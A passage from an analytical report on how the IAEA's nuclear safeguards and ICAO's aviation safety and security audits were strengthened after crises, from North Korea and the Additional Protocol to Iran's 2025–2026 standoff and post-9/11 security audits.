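The agency's first chance to use the reaffirmed powers against a government's wishes came in North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and its government told inspectors that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation. Swipe samples from its reprocessing plant showed that there had been several. The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores, where samples could have shown how much plutonium the country had made.

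Blix asked to visit both. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites, and in early 1993 he formally requested a special inspection. When the secretariat showed the Board the satellite pictures, the members reacted with stunned silence, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. The Board accepted the evidence and, for the first time in the agency's history, demanded a special inspection without delay. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which could not make it comply. The United States and North Korea then negotiated a deal that froze the plants under IAEA supervision.

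The agency had detected the false declaration without any new treaty power. Detection was probably easier because the suspect buildings stood close to declared ones, where inspectors were already working. The second problem was that the agency depended on the Security Council for enforcement. Better detection would not have solved this, and none of the reforms that followed changed it.

South Africa was a more encouraging case in the same years. It joined the NPT in 1991 and let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They asked about a suspicious test shaft in the Kalahari Desert and an abandoned building near a nuclear site, and in 1993 the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The agency eventually found no sign that the country's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. With broad access and a willing government, it could check whether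 a declaration was complete as well as correct.

### Programme 93+2 and Committee 24

In September 1992, Blix asked a standing group of outside experts how the agency could look for undeclared activities and save money. In April 1993 the group recommended environmental sampling and wider use of information, among other measures. Board members liked the general direction but wanted to know about costs and legal consequences. Germany worried that the agency would look like an international police force, and India feared "police on the prowl".

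The secretariat responded with Programme 93+2, which it started in December 1993 with a two-year deadline. The deadline was partly political, because governments were to meet in 1995 to decide whether to extend the NPT. A manager, six task officers and representatives of the legal and external relations divisions studied each measure's costs, legal basis and technical merits. Environmental sampling went through field trials in 12 countries.

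By March 1995 the Board had to decide what the existing safeguards agreements allowed. It could issue an interpretation under which the old text already permitted most of the new measures. The secretariat advised caution, arguing that each agreement was a contract between the agency and a state, so the agency could not decide its meaning alone. States could allow extra measures voluntarily, but they could later withdraw that permission. The secretariat wanted a further legal instrument with each state. The Board did endorse the broad principle that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations.

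The secretariat then split its proposals in two. Part 1 contained measures it could carry out under existing agreements, such as environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited, remote monitoring, and analysis of published information. For sampling, it relied on a clause in INFCIRC/153 that permits "other objective methods" of proven technical feasibility, and the field trials helped to demonstrate that sampling was feasible. The Board took note of the Part 1 plan in June 1995 and urged states to cooperate. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority, mainly wider access and reports on activities involving no nuclear material.

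This division let the easier reforms go ahead without waiting for the harder ones. It also showed the secretariat's restraint. The staff argued against the broad reading of the old text that an organization trying to escape its members' control would have chosen.

In June 1996 the secretariat presented a draft protocol for Part 2. The measures had been studied for five years and the United States wanted to approve them at once, but most members wanted to go through the text first. After twelve hours of debate over two days, the Board handed the draft to a committee open to member states, known as Committee 24 because it was the Board's 24th. The committee held four official sessions between July 1996 and April 1997 and, by the Acronym Institute's count, met 55 times. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper from Brookhaven, says the talks went quickly because they began with a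 fairly complete draft. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, on 15 May 1997.

### What the protocol added and what states removed

| What Iraq had exploited | Change | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared buildings beside inspected ones | Access to any place on a nuclear site | Additional Protocol |
| Large plants still under construction | Design information due when a state decides to build | Board decision of 1992, through revised subsidiary arrangements |
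| Home-produced uranium concentrate | Information about nuclear material from mines to waste, and access to it | Additional Protocol |
| Workshops and research that used no nuclear material | Reports on fuel-cycle research and on listed kinds of manufacturing | Additional Protocol |
| Imported specialised equipment | Export reports, voluntary from 1993 and then compulsory for states with a protocol | Voluntary scheme, then Additional Protocol |
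| Secret sites elsewhere in the country | Access to resolve a question or inconsistency; environmental samples at more locations | Additional Protocol |

The new visits are called complementary access. The agency must normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough when inspectors are already on a site. States must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, because a government that can require a new visa for each visit can learn of inspections in advance.

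Under the protocol, inspectors can request a visit to an undeclared place only if they connect the request to a question about the country's information, and the state may protect commercial or military secrets during the visit. During the talks, Brazil objected that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private firms, all of which might become subject to inspection. The secretariat replied that it did not expect to request access to such manufacturers. Rosenthal and colleagues compare this reply with the Board's earlier remark about "rare" special inspections and warn that such assurances can make a right hard to use.

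States removed several proposals before the final text:

- Routine import reports. A state with a protocol reports its exports of listed items every quarter, but it reports imports only when the agency asks, as Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, explain. The agency therefore cannot routinely match one country's sales against another's purchases.
- Dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The United States strongly favoured including them, and an informal draft in November 1995 did so. The final lists contain none that relate to the fuel cycle or to making a weapon.
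- Information about commercial, industrial and military activities near nuclear sites. The secretariat suggested this in 1994 and dropped it the following spring.
- Compulsion. Some members wanted the protocol to be mandatory for countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements, but it remained voluntary. Mayhew reads the insistence on this as a way to get the document approved.

The Board can amend the protocol's lists of reportable activities and equipment on the advice of a working group of experts, and a change takes effect four months later without a new round of ratifications. The European Union had wanted each addition to the equipment list to require a specific amendment to the protocol. The Board's power has been of limited practical use so far, since the lists that Goodman and Stern discussed in 2023 still dated from the 1990s.

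### Why the negotiations succeeded

Rosenthal and colleagues give the most weight to American leadership. US officials lobbied other capitals throughout, with support from the White House. Germany resisted at first because of the burden on its nuclear industry, and one German account says it took a telephone call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change its position. Rosenthal and colleagues worked for or with US government laboratories, and the US Department of Energy paid for their review, so their emphasis on the American role calls for some caution, though the German account does offer independent support for it.

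They also credit Blix, who stayed engaged throughout, and his staff, who provided strong technical support. States that cared most about cost found common ground with those that wanted a stronger agency. The five nuclear-weapon states agreed to accept at least some of the measures themselves, which addressed a complaint from nearly every other participant. The United States accepted all the measures, while Russia and China accepted only those that concerned their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. Finally, circumstances were unusually favourable. Iraq had lost a war and could not influence the discussions, North Korea was a continuing reminder of the danger, and several other countries were giving up weapons programmes or joining the NPT.

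Mayhew gives more weight to consultation. The secretariat discussed its proposals so often with member states that they came to regard the reform as their own, and the negotiators kept technical questions apart from unrelated political quarrels. This explanation is compatible with the one based on US pressure, which may explain why a reluctant Germany agreed but not why so many other governments tolerated six years of work on the details.

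Deliberate delegation fits this case best of the theories in the previous section. States granted the powers openly, after a shock had brought their views closer together, and the secretariat asked permission before it went beyond existing law. State power explains part of the result, but the United States, the strongest state, failed to get dual-use reporting. It signed its own protocol in June 1998 but brought it into force only in January 2009.

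The timing is harder to explain with the short-window theory. The Board took its first decisions within a year, but the protocol took six years, and by then Iraq had long since stopped being front-page news. North Korea may have renewed the sense of urgency. The secretariat probably also helped by repeatedly bringing new drafts to the Board, which kept the subject on the agenda.

### Uptake and quieter changes after 1997

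Because the protocol is optional, the Board's vote gave the agency no new right in any particular country. By mid-December 1999 the Board had approved 46 protocols, but only eight were in force. By March 2009, 90 NPT members had concluded one, and about 140 states have now done so. The total understates the importance of the gaps, because the countries without a protocol in force in 2009 included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran, which all had more than one nuclear facility. Mexico, which also had none in force then, has since joined.

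Exporters could have pressed countries to accept the protocol by refusing to sell to those without one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group discussed this in October 1997, and Fischer guessed correctly that it would hesitate. The group adopted such a condition in 2011, but only for enrichment and reprocessing technology, and it allowed an alternative that suited Argentina and Brazil.

The agency offered its own incentive to adopt the protocol. In 2002 the Board approved, with little discussion, a framework for "integrated safeguards". If a country had a protocol and the agency found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, inspectors could relax some routine checks on less sensitive material. The change required no new treaty. Mayhew attributes the easy approval partly to momentum from the protocol and partly to the promise of lower costs.

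The agency has also closed a loophole without a new disaster to prompt it. Since the 1970s, countries with very little nuclear material had been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the duties in their safeguards agreement and left the agency almost no means of checking that they still qualified. In September 2005 the Board changed the standard text. Countries that sign the new version must submit an initial inventory, report any decision to build a nuclear facility and admit inspectors. Countries that already have or plan such a facility cannot sign it. Mayhew describes the change as a proactive step by the secretariat. However, the exposure of a Pakistani-led smuggling network the year before had kept governments alert, and most of the countries concerned had little nuclear industry to protect. Each country still had to agree to the new terms, and some had not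 done so almost twenty years later. Committee 25, a special committee created in 2005 to strengthen safeguards further, achieved nothing.

The agency later caused a dispute by extending the "state-level concept", under which it plans inspections around a country as a whole, including the routes by which it could most plausibly obtain material for a bomb. The idea dates from the 1990s, and the agency already applied it to some countries under integrated safeguards. The secretariat then set out to apply it to every country with a safeguards agreement. At the 2012 General Conference, Russia and several other states complained that the secretariat was changing the system without the Board's approval. They feared that inspectors would treat countries unequally and rely on intelligence from hostile governments. Director General Yukiya Amano assured states in two long reports, in 2013 and 2014,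 that the agency would stay within each country's existing agreement, and the objections quietened.

This episode resembles mission creep much more than the protocol does. The growth was gradual and came from the staff's own methods, and states reacted by demanding closer oversight. But the secretariat had presented the earlier version to the Board in 2002, so it is hard to say it was hiding anything. Governments may not have noticed how far the idea could go until it applied to them.

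### Iran and the limits of consent

Iran has given up the newer obligations one at a time. It signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it, applying it voluntarily until early 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 under a nuclear deal with six major powers. It also stopped applying the 1992 rule on early design information, although the IAEA maintains that a state cannot drop that rule on its own. That left the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which is binding.

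On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of that agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. In July Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

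Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Director General Rafael Grossi said at the Board's November 2026 meeting that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and argued that no technical obstacle prevented inspections.

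The agency has lost track of Iran's most sensitive material, which it last estimated at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) reports these details and also describes a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. They never went, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is, a gap that the 1992 rule on design information was meant to prevent.

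Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed under threats of further American attacks, and that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed. It also stressed the need to keep information about its nuclear programme confidential. This differs from an ordinary refusal because a government that expects more bombing has a reason to hide where its nuclear material is. The agency's lack of access is still a serious gap, whoever caused it.

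After Iraq's military defeat, the Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire, which opened every site to inspectors. The bombing of Iran came without such a settlement and ended most of the agency's access. The agency can report the breach to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea, but it cannot force Iran to admit inspectors.

Iran could also end the legal obligation itself, because its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it belongs to the NPT, which a member can leave on three months' notice. A foreign ministry spokesman promised to respect the treaty for as long as Iran remains a party, according to Xinhua. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that the head of a parliamentary committee said in late November 2026 that several withdrawal bills were ready and parliament was waiting for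 the leadership to decide.

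## Turning voluntary checks into mandatory ones: ICAO safety audits

The IAEA's Additional Protocol stayed optional, but ICAO's members made aviation safety audits mandatory. In the mid-1990s ICAO began checking countries that requested it, and in 1998 the members agreed that it would audit all of them. They did this without amending the Chicago Convention.

### Standards without checks

Under the Chicago Convention, a country must accept another member's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards. But for half a century ICAO had no regular way of checking whether countries met them. Governments were required to notify ICAO of differences between their own rules and its standards, but a great many told it nothing about how far they complied, according to Mondaq's *Aviation Safety Oversight*.

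Until 1991, the US Department of Transportation also assumed, in effect, that every country that had signed the convention was following the standards, according to *Aviation Safety* (1992) by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The department treated a licence from an airline's home government as evidence that the airline could operate safely.

### The United States starts checking

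In January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 from Colombia ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, near New York. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then started planning a programme to assess foreign governments' aviation authorities, not individual airlines, against ICAO's standards. FAA guidance still cites the accident as the programme's starting point. The FAA began its visits in August 1991 and formalised the policy a year later.

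Nine of the first 15 countries failed the FAA's review. Some had no safety inspectors, and some had no aviation regulations at all. The FAA chose countries because one of their airlines had applied to fly to the United States, so the failure rate is weak evidence about the rest of the world. The U.S. government turned away new airlines from the countries that failed but mostly let those already flying to the United States continue. Officials told GAO that they had to consider possible retaliation against American carriers.

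The policy soon became tougher. Li (1994) told Congress in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA had assessed 30 countries by September 1994, and that 17 passed, four received conditional ratings and nine failed. Some of the 17 had failed at first and improved with the FAA's help. Airlines from the nine that failed could serve the United States only with aircraft and crews leased from a country that had passed. That month the Secretary of Transportation published the names of the countries that had fallen short, including Ghana, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic.

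### From volunteers to every member

In 1992 ICAO's Assembly noted concern that some members might be struggling to supervise their airlines, and it asked other states to help those members with money and expertise. Three years later, some governments complained that ICAO still had no way to ensure that members met their obligations. ICAO responded with a voluntary assessment programme, which member states funded through donations.

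The assessments covered three of the convention's technical annexes, on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. Participation was voluntary, but a country that took part had 90 days to produce a plan for correcting any deficiencies (ICAO, 1997). Only the assessed country saw the results.

ICAO completed 67 assessments within two years and concluded that weak oversight was a worldwide problem. By October 1998, 85 of its 185 members had requested an assessment. ICAO had carried out 70, along with 30 follow-ups, as Warwick reported for *Flight International*. Assad Kotaite, president of ICAO's Council, said governments lacked information, money or national legislation, rather than the political will to follow the standards.

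The heads of national aviation authorities discussed the findings in Montreal in November 1997. They recommended compulsory audits funded from ICAO's regular budget. The Assembly agreed by consensus in Resolution A32-11 on 2 October 1998 and set aside $5 million for the first three years. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in January 1999, nine years after the Avianca crash.

### Why governments agreed

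The American assessments gave other governments a reason to want an alternative. FlightGlobal reported from the 1997 conference that many countries resented US and European officials acting as safety police. Those officials were also glad to give up the role. A European Commission regulator said, "Instead of us being the bad guys, Icao will take that role."

But the United States and the Commission said they would keep their own checks, and the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* still exists, so a country that accepted an ICAO audit could still face an American one. The threat was also remote for much of the world, since airlines from only 94 countries held US licences in 1992, when ICAO had 173 members. American pressure explains why ICAO had to act to remain the main authority on safety, but it explains less well why a country with no flights to the United States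 would agree to an audit.

The voluntary assessments probably mattered more in that respect. They gave ICAO its own evidence that the problem went beyond the countries the FAA had failed. Dozens of governments had also been assessed and found that the result was advice, not punishment. The voluntary phase's limited reach was another argument for compulsion, because 100 members had never asked for an assessment. However, most of the testimony about the voluntary phase's success comes from ICAO and Kotaite, who both wanted the programme to grow.

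Regular funding was more a necessary condition for mandatory audits than a motive for them. Donations could pay for audits of some countries, but ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* explains that a programme within the regular budget could apply the same criteria to all countries. The programme was also cheap. The $5 million came to about $27,000 per member, and Kotaite said nobody had questioned it.

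The mild consequences of a poor audit may have mattered as much as any of this. Delegates in 1997 rejected a blacklist like the FAA's because they thought governments would not support one. The Assembly told states to use audit results only for safety, not for commercial gain. Critics complained that ICAO could still do little about persistent offenders, but a stricter scheme might well have lost the consensus. Because the Assembly took no vote, it is hard to tell which governments were reluctant.

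State power explains part of this case, since ICAO adopted the American method of assessing governments instead of airlines. But the standards were already ICAO's own, and the US had to follow them too. Kotaite said the move to compulsory audits came from within ICAO, but its officials sought the members' approval openly, as the IAEA's secretariat had done with the Additional Protocol, so this again looks like deliberate delegation. The short-window theory fits poorly, because the crash led to quick action only in Washington.

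### How an audit works

The Chicago Convention does not mention audits, so ICAO signs a memorandum of understanding with each state, using a standard text that the Council approved and that states may not modify. In *The Legitimacy of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit*, Detra (2006) argues that the programme is legitimate even though the convention's drafters did not foresee it, but recommends amending the convention to strengthen it. In terms of the legal routes described earlier, the Assembly added a new task and each government then consented to it by agreement.

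Auditors look at eight "critical elements" of a government's oversight system:

1. aviation legislation
2. detailed operating regulations
3. a properly funded aviation authority
4. qualified technical staff
5. technical guidance and tools
6. licensing and certification
7. continuing surveillance of airlines and others
8. action to resolve safety problems

For each element they work through standard questions about areas such as aircraft operations, air navigation and airports. The 2020 edition had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. If the government cannot produce enough evidence of compliance, the auditors mark the answer "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. ICAO then calculates a score, which it calls effective implementation:

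effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers would score 70 percent. The formula weights every question equally, so an out-of-date procedure can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO now also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

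The government receives a draft report and has 45 days to comment. It also submits a corrective action plan, which ICAO assesses. When the government reports that it has carried out the plan, ICAO checks the evidence, on a further visit or from documents, before closing a finding. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) sets out these steps.

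For the most serious failures, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". This means that a government's oversight is too weak to ensure that ICAO's standards are applied. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* points out that it does not necessarily mean a particular airline or airport is unsafe.

### How disclosure widened

| Stage | Who could see the results |
|---|---|
| Voluntary assessments | The assessed country only |
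| Audits from 1999 | Summary for all member states, on a secure website |
| Expanded audits from 2005 | Full report for all member states |
| After the 2006 conference | The public, if the audited country consented |
| After the 2007 Assembly | Unresolved significant safety concerns sent at once to all member states |
| Now | Scores for each country in a public online viewer |

The biggest step, publishing the audit results, followed a run of crashes. By Detra's count, 11 fatal commercial jet accidents killed 805 people in 2005, after two of the safest years since 1945. In *No Room for Complacency*, Kotaite (2006) wrote that six major accidents in August and September 2005 were a reminder of problems found in audits since 1999. He proposed a conference, and in March 2006 aviation chiefs from 153 countries agreed to put audit results on ICAO's public website.

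Each country still had to consent. By the end of 2006, 87 of the 189 members had done so, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an independent safety group. All had agreed by mid-2008, but most chose to release only a one-page chart (Rosenkrans, *Going Public Again*, 2008). The short-window theory fits this episode much better than it fits the creation of the audits. Governments were able to act within about six months because the reports already existed.

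### Wider scope and continuous monitoring

The audits had expanded before those accidents. In 2001 the Assembly approved adding three more annexes, on air traffic services, accident investigation and airports. The Council then decided in 2004 that going annex by annex was inefficient, as ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* recounts. From 2005 the audits covered the safety provisions in 16 of the convention's 18 annexes. The exceptions were border formalities and security, and ICAO audits security separately.

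Every member had to host at least one of the new audits by the end of 2010, so ICAO had to carry out about 40 a year. The Flight Safety Foundation reviewed the results from the first 53 countries and warned that the industry was expanding on "a very fragile safety oversight foundation".

Auditing countries on fixed cycles took ICAO a lot of work and repeatedly burdened those that were already doing well. Since January 2013 it has used continuous monitoring instead. Governments update their information online, and ICAO decides where to send auditors based on past results, air traffic volume and progress on earlier findings. It can also send a smaller team to check a few subjects. Some countries now wait a long time for a full audit. The United States had one in 2024, its first since 2007, according to AVweb's *ICAO Launches Probe Of U.S. Aviation Safety Infrastructure*.

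By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, including Afghanistan and Iraq, where it had only reviewed documents. The six it had never audited were Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen and three small island states. Governments postponed ten audits and related activities between 2022 and 2024, and ICAO (2025) urged them not to postpone without a compelling reason. If a government keeps putting off an audit, ICAO can demand information and may eventually declare a significant safety concern.

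The programme is also short of staff. Experienced auditors are retiring, ICAO's budget is not growing in nominal terms, and much of the work depends on experts lent by governments.

### Scores and accidents

The average score across 159 countries rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent at the end of 2024, although ICAO's paper for its 2025 Assembly gives 67.7 percent for the same date. By early 2026 the average was 70.5 percent, according to Observer24's *NCAA surpasses global aviation safety benchmark*. Of the 187 audited members, 133 scored at least 60 percent.

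Governments do better at writing rules than at enforcing them. In 2024, the average score was 78 percent for aviation legislation and 57 percent for resolving safety problems. Scores for resolving safety problems averaged about 36 percent in western and central Africa, compared with 70 percent in Europe and the North Atlantic region. At the end of 2024, six countries, including Russia and Ecuador, had nine unresolved significant safety concerns between them.

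Over the decade, 50 repeat audits produced a higher score than the country's previous audit and 39 produced a lower one, with an average gain of about five points. Between 2022 and 2024, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Scores can fall when experienced inspectors leave, but ICAO also revises its questions and picks countries partly by risk, so a lower score does not always mean that oversight got worse.

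ICAO's evidence that the audits prevent accidents is weaker than its evidence that oversight has improved. ICAO compared the actual number of fatal accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999, adjusted for the growth in traffic. Actual accidents fell well below the projection after 1999. But aircraft technology and other safety measures improved over the same years, as ICAO acknowledges, and the comparison has no group of countries without audits. It also does not test whether a country's audit score predicts its accidents. That would require comparing accident rates in high-scoring and low-scoring countries after each audit, adjusting for differences in traffic, aircraft and wealth. Even then there would be few accidents to compare, because most countries have no fatal airline accident in a typical year.

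## Extending standards and audits to a new threat: ICAO and aviation security

The states that wrote the Chicago Convention in 1944 wanted safe and orderly flight. They made no provision for hijackings or bombings, which they could hardly have foreseen, according to ICAO's *Annex 17- Security*. ICAO now sets security standards for airports and airlines and audits how well governments apply them. It adopted the standards in response to the hijackings around 1970. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it introduced compulsory audits modelled on its safety audits.

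### The hijacking conventions

ICAO's lawyers began studying crime on board aircraft in 1953, well before hijacking was common. It was often unclear which country could prosecute an offence committed over the high seas, and the Tokyo Convention of 1963 dealt with this. It also required states to help return a hijacked aircraft to its commander's control and to let the passengers travel on. But it did not create an offence of hijacking, as the Commonwealth Secretariat notes. The convention came into force only in December 1969 and had a modest effect, partly because several countries involved in hijackings refused to sign, according to the International Peace Institute's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*.

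By then hijackings had multiplied. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* counts 305 worldwide between 1968 and 1972, but no more than ten in any earlier year. Many hijackers wanted to go to Cuba or demanded a ransom, and most incidents ended without deaths.

Governments agreed on two more conventions. The Hague Convention of December 1970, printed in Tractatenblad (1971), the Dutch treaty series, obliges each party to make hijacking punishable by "severe penalties". A country that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite the suspect or submit the case for prosecution. The Montreal Convention of September 1971 covers sabotage, such as placing a bomb on an aircraft. It contains the same duty to extradite or submit for prosecution and, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, also requires a state to take a suspect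 into custody where the circumstances warrant it.

Neither convention set a penalty for governments that sheltered hijackers. The international pilots' federation called a 24-hour worldwide stoppage over this on 19 June 1972. On the same day the ICAO Council ordered work on a treaty with sanctions, but a conference in Rome the next year failed to agree on one.

ICAO's *Legal Instruments related to Aviation Security* credits ICAO and its members with a considerable reduction in hijackings during 1971. The yearly totals in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011) fell from 74 in 1970 to 55 in 1971. The Hague Convention can explain little of that drop, because it was in force for less than three months of 1971. Hijackings fell further between 1972 and 1973, from 56 to 22, and most of that drop was in hijackings of American aircraft, which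 fell from 26 to 2. In 1973 the FAA began to require screening of all passengers and their hand luggage, but the United States and Cuba also made an agreement on hijackers that year, so the drop cannot be credited to screening alone. The most effective measures seem to have been national or bilateral. ICAO's history acknowledges that after Rome, states had to act on their own.

### Annex 17

ICAO held an extraordinary Assembly on security in June 1970 and sent draft standards to member states in December 1972. On 22 March 1974 the Council adopted them as Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention. The legal basis was Article 37, according to the foreword reproduced by GlobalSpec. That article does not list security, but its open-ended wording allowed ICAO to address it without amending the convention and waiting for ratifications.

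The conventions dealt mainly with punishing attackers, whereas the annex sets out what governments should do to prevent attacks. Its provisions now include access to restricted areas, passenger and baggage screening, cargo, and the training of security staff.

The annex came nearly four years after the extraordinary Assembly, when the wave of hijackings that prompted it had already subsided. As with any ICAO standard, states can also notify ICAO that their rules differ from the annex. In late 2019 the Council adopted a standard requiring full screening of everyone other than passengers who enters restricted areas of an airport. The United States filed a difference the following July because it treats physical screening of staff as only one layer of protection, according to AAAE's *Security Policy Alert* (2020).

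In the 1980s, several states also turned to ICAO because debates about terrorism in the UN General Assembly and Security Council had become highly political, and they preferred to work through technical agencies. The International Peace Institute reports that the US State Department made it a policy to take hijacking cases to ICAO instead of the Security Council. In 1986, after a surge of attacks, ICAO set up a panel of 15 security experts to review its standards.

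### Lockerbie

On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Within six weeks, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (1989) urged governments to speed up a revision of Annex 17 that was already under way. Ministers attended a meeting of the ICAO Council on 15 and 16 February. A British minister told Parliament that the meeting's purpose was to agree on work that states would take forward through ICAO rather than individually (Hansard, 1989).

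The main new treaty required manufacturers to mark plastic explosives with a substance that detectors can pick up. States adopted it in March 1991, and it came into force in June 1998.

ICAO also carried out "technical evaluations" of security in countries that volunteered for them. According to ICAO, these showed that compliance with Annex 17 fell well short worldwide. The voluntary safety assessments had produced a similar finding, and ICAO's members made safety audits compulsory soon afterwards. They did not make security audits compulsory until after September 2001, despite the evaluations' findings.

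### From attack to audit in fourteen months

ICAO's Assembly normally meets every three years, and a regular session happened to fall just after the attacks. ICAO gives most of the sequence that followed:

- **October 2001:** The Assembly adopted Resolution A33-1, which directed the Council and the Secretary General to consider a security audit programme. It also told the Council to convene a ministerial conference.
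- **December 2001:** The Council amended Annex 17, with new provisions on sharing information about threats and protecting the cockpit.
- **19–20 February 2002:** The conference in Montreal endorsed a plan that included "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized audits" of all members.
- **June 2002:** The Council adopted the Aviation Security Plan of Action.
- **November 2002:** ICAO carried out the first audit under the new Universal Security Audit Programme.

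The December amendment also applied parts of Annex 17 to domestic flights, which no other annex does. ICAO's founding treaty is about international aviation, but the extension made sense because all four aircraft hijacked on 11 September were on domestic routes.

ICAO's security audits began fourteen months after the crisis that prompted them, while its safety audits had taken nine years to follow a crash. The security audits came sooner largely because ICAO had been running compulsory safety audits since 1999 and its voluntary evaluations had already shown where security was weak. The Government of Canada (2002) described the new programme as an expansion of ICAO's voluntary work. The case therefore fits the short-window theory.

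Powerful states also supported the audit plan. Raymond Benjamin, head of the European civil aviation conference's secretariat, told Learmount before the Montreal meeting that Europe had a unified position "in full agreement with that of the USA". Delegates from 154 countries attended, according to UN News' *UN civil aviation organization to develop new global airport security regime*. Urs Haldimann, the Swiss official who chaired the meeting, said there was reluctance among states that now faced huge investments, but that in principle they could no longer withdraw (Swissinfo's *Aviation ministers take steps to improve airline security*). Unlike the Security Council's Resolution 1373, the audit plan also subjected its strongest backers to new scrutiny, and ICAO audited the United States in 2023.

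A new treaty took far longer. The Beijing Convention, which makes it a crime to use a civil aircraft as a weapon, came into force almost 17 years after the attacks.

| Shock | New treaty | Action through ICAO's existing powers |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings, 1968–72 | Hague Convention: agreed December 1970, in force October 1971 | Annex 17, March 1974 |
| Lockerbie, December 1988 | Plastic explosives convention: agreed March 1991, in force June 1998 | Voluntary evaluations |
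| 11 September 2001 | Beijing Convention: agreed September 2010, in force July 2018 | Annex 17 amended December 2001; audits from November 2002 |

Using existing powers is not always quicker than making a new treaty. The Hague Convention was in force more than two years before the Council adopted Annex 17, partly because it needed only ten ratifications to take effect, compared with 22 for the Beijing Convention.

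### Who paid

The plan of action was to cost $17.1 million for 2002 to 2004. ICAO asked its members for $15.4 million of this, or 90 percent, in voluntary contributions. The Montreal conference had recommended voluntary funding only until the regular budget could cover the cost.

ICAO's *Developments since the 33rd Session of the Assembly* (2004) lists the contributions received. By 10 September 2004, 53 states had paid $10.9 million, or 71 percent of the amount requested, and more than 130 members had paid nothing. The United States gave a third of the money received. France paid well above its suggested share, Germany paid less than half of its share, and Vanuatu paid slightly more than the $9,250 suggested for the smallest contributors.

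The shortfall did not delay the audits, because ICAO transferred money from other funds and spent more slowly than planned. It expected the audits to cost $4.3 million over the three years, slightly over budget. But it expected to spend only $1.8 million of the $2.7 million set aside for assistance and follow-up, and $0.2 million of the $1.2 million for training centres. Some delay in assistance was natural, since ICAO had to find deficiencies before it could help correct them, but a poor country could easily have received its list of deficiencies well before any help.

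The temporary arrangement has lasted, and in 2025 the Council reported that both the safety and security audits had come to depend more on voluntary funding and seconded staff.

### What the audits found

Between 2002 and 2007 ICAO audited 181 member states and one special administrative region. It could not audit the other nine members because of United Nations restrictions on travel to dangerous places. Auditors checked whether a country met the standards in Annex 17 and whether it had the laws, the authority and the inspectors to keep meeting them. Most countries had very few qualified security inspectors, and some had none, according to International Airport Review's *A roadmap to better security*.

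ICAO then made 172 follow-up visits between 2005 and 2009, usually in the second year after an audit. ICAO reports that the visits revealed "significant improvement", but countries still had substantial work to do before they would comply fully. That result probably overstates the programme's success, because the sample left out some of the worst performers. Some countries got no visit because they had never produced a plan for correcting their deficiencies, or had made too little progress with it.

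A second round of audits, from January 2008 to June 2013, covered 177 states. By then, follow-up visits had shown that improvement varied widely between regions, and often between neighbouring countries. ICAO explains that it sometimes referred a country for assistance before auditing it again if its earlier results were poor enough. Since January 2015, ICAO has used risk-based continuous monitoring, as in the safety programme (Uniting Aviation's *A new direction*).

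It is hard to say whether any of this has prevented attacks. Hijackings became very rare after 2001, but Our World in Data describes the decline as sudden and links it to reinforced cockpit doors and stricter screening, and ICAO had hardly begun its audits by then. The audits may have helped spread those measures to countries that would otherwise have adopted them slowly, but hijacking counts alone cannot show whether they did.

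### Secrecy and its partial relaxation

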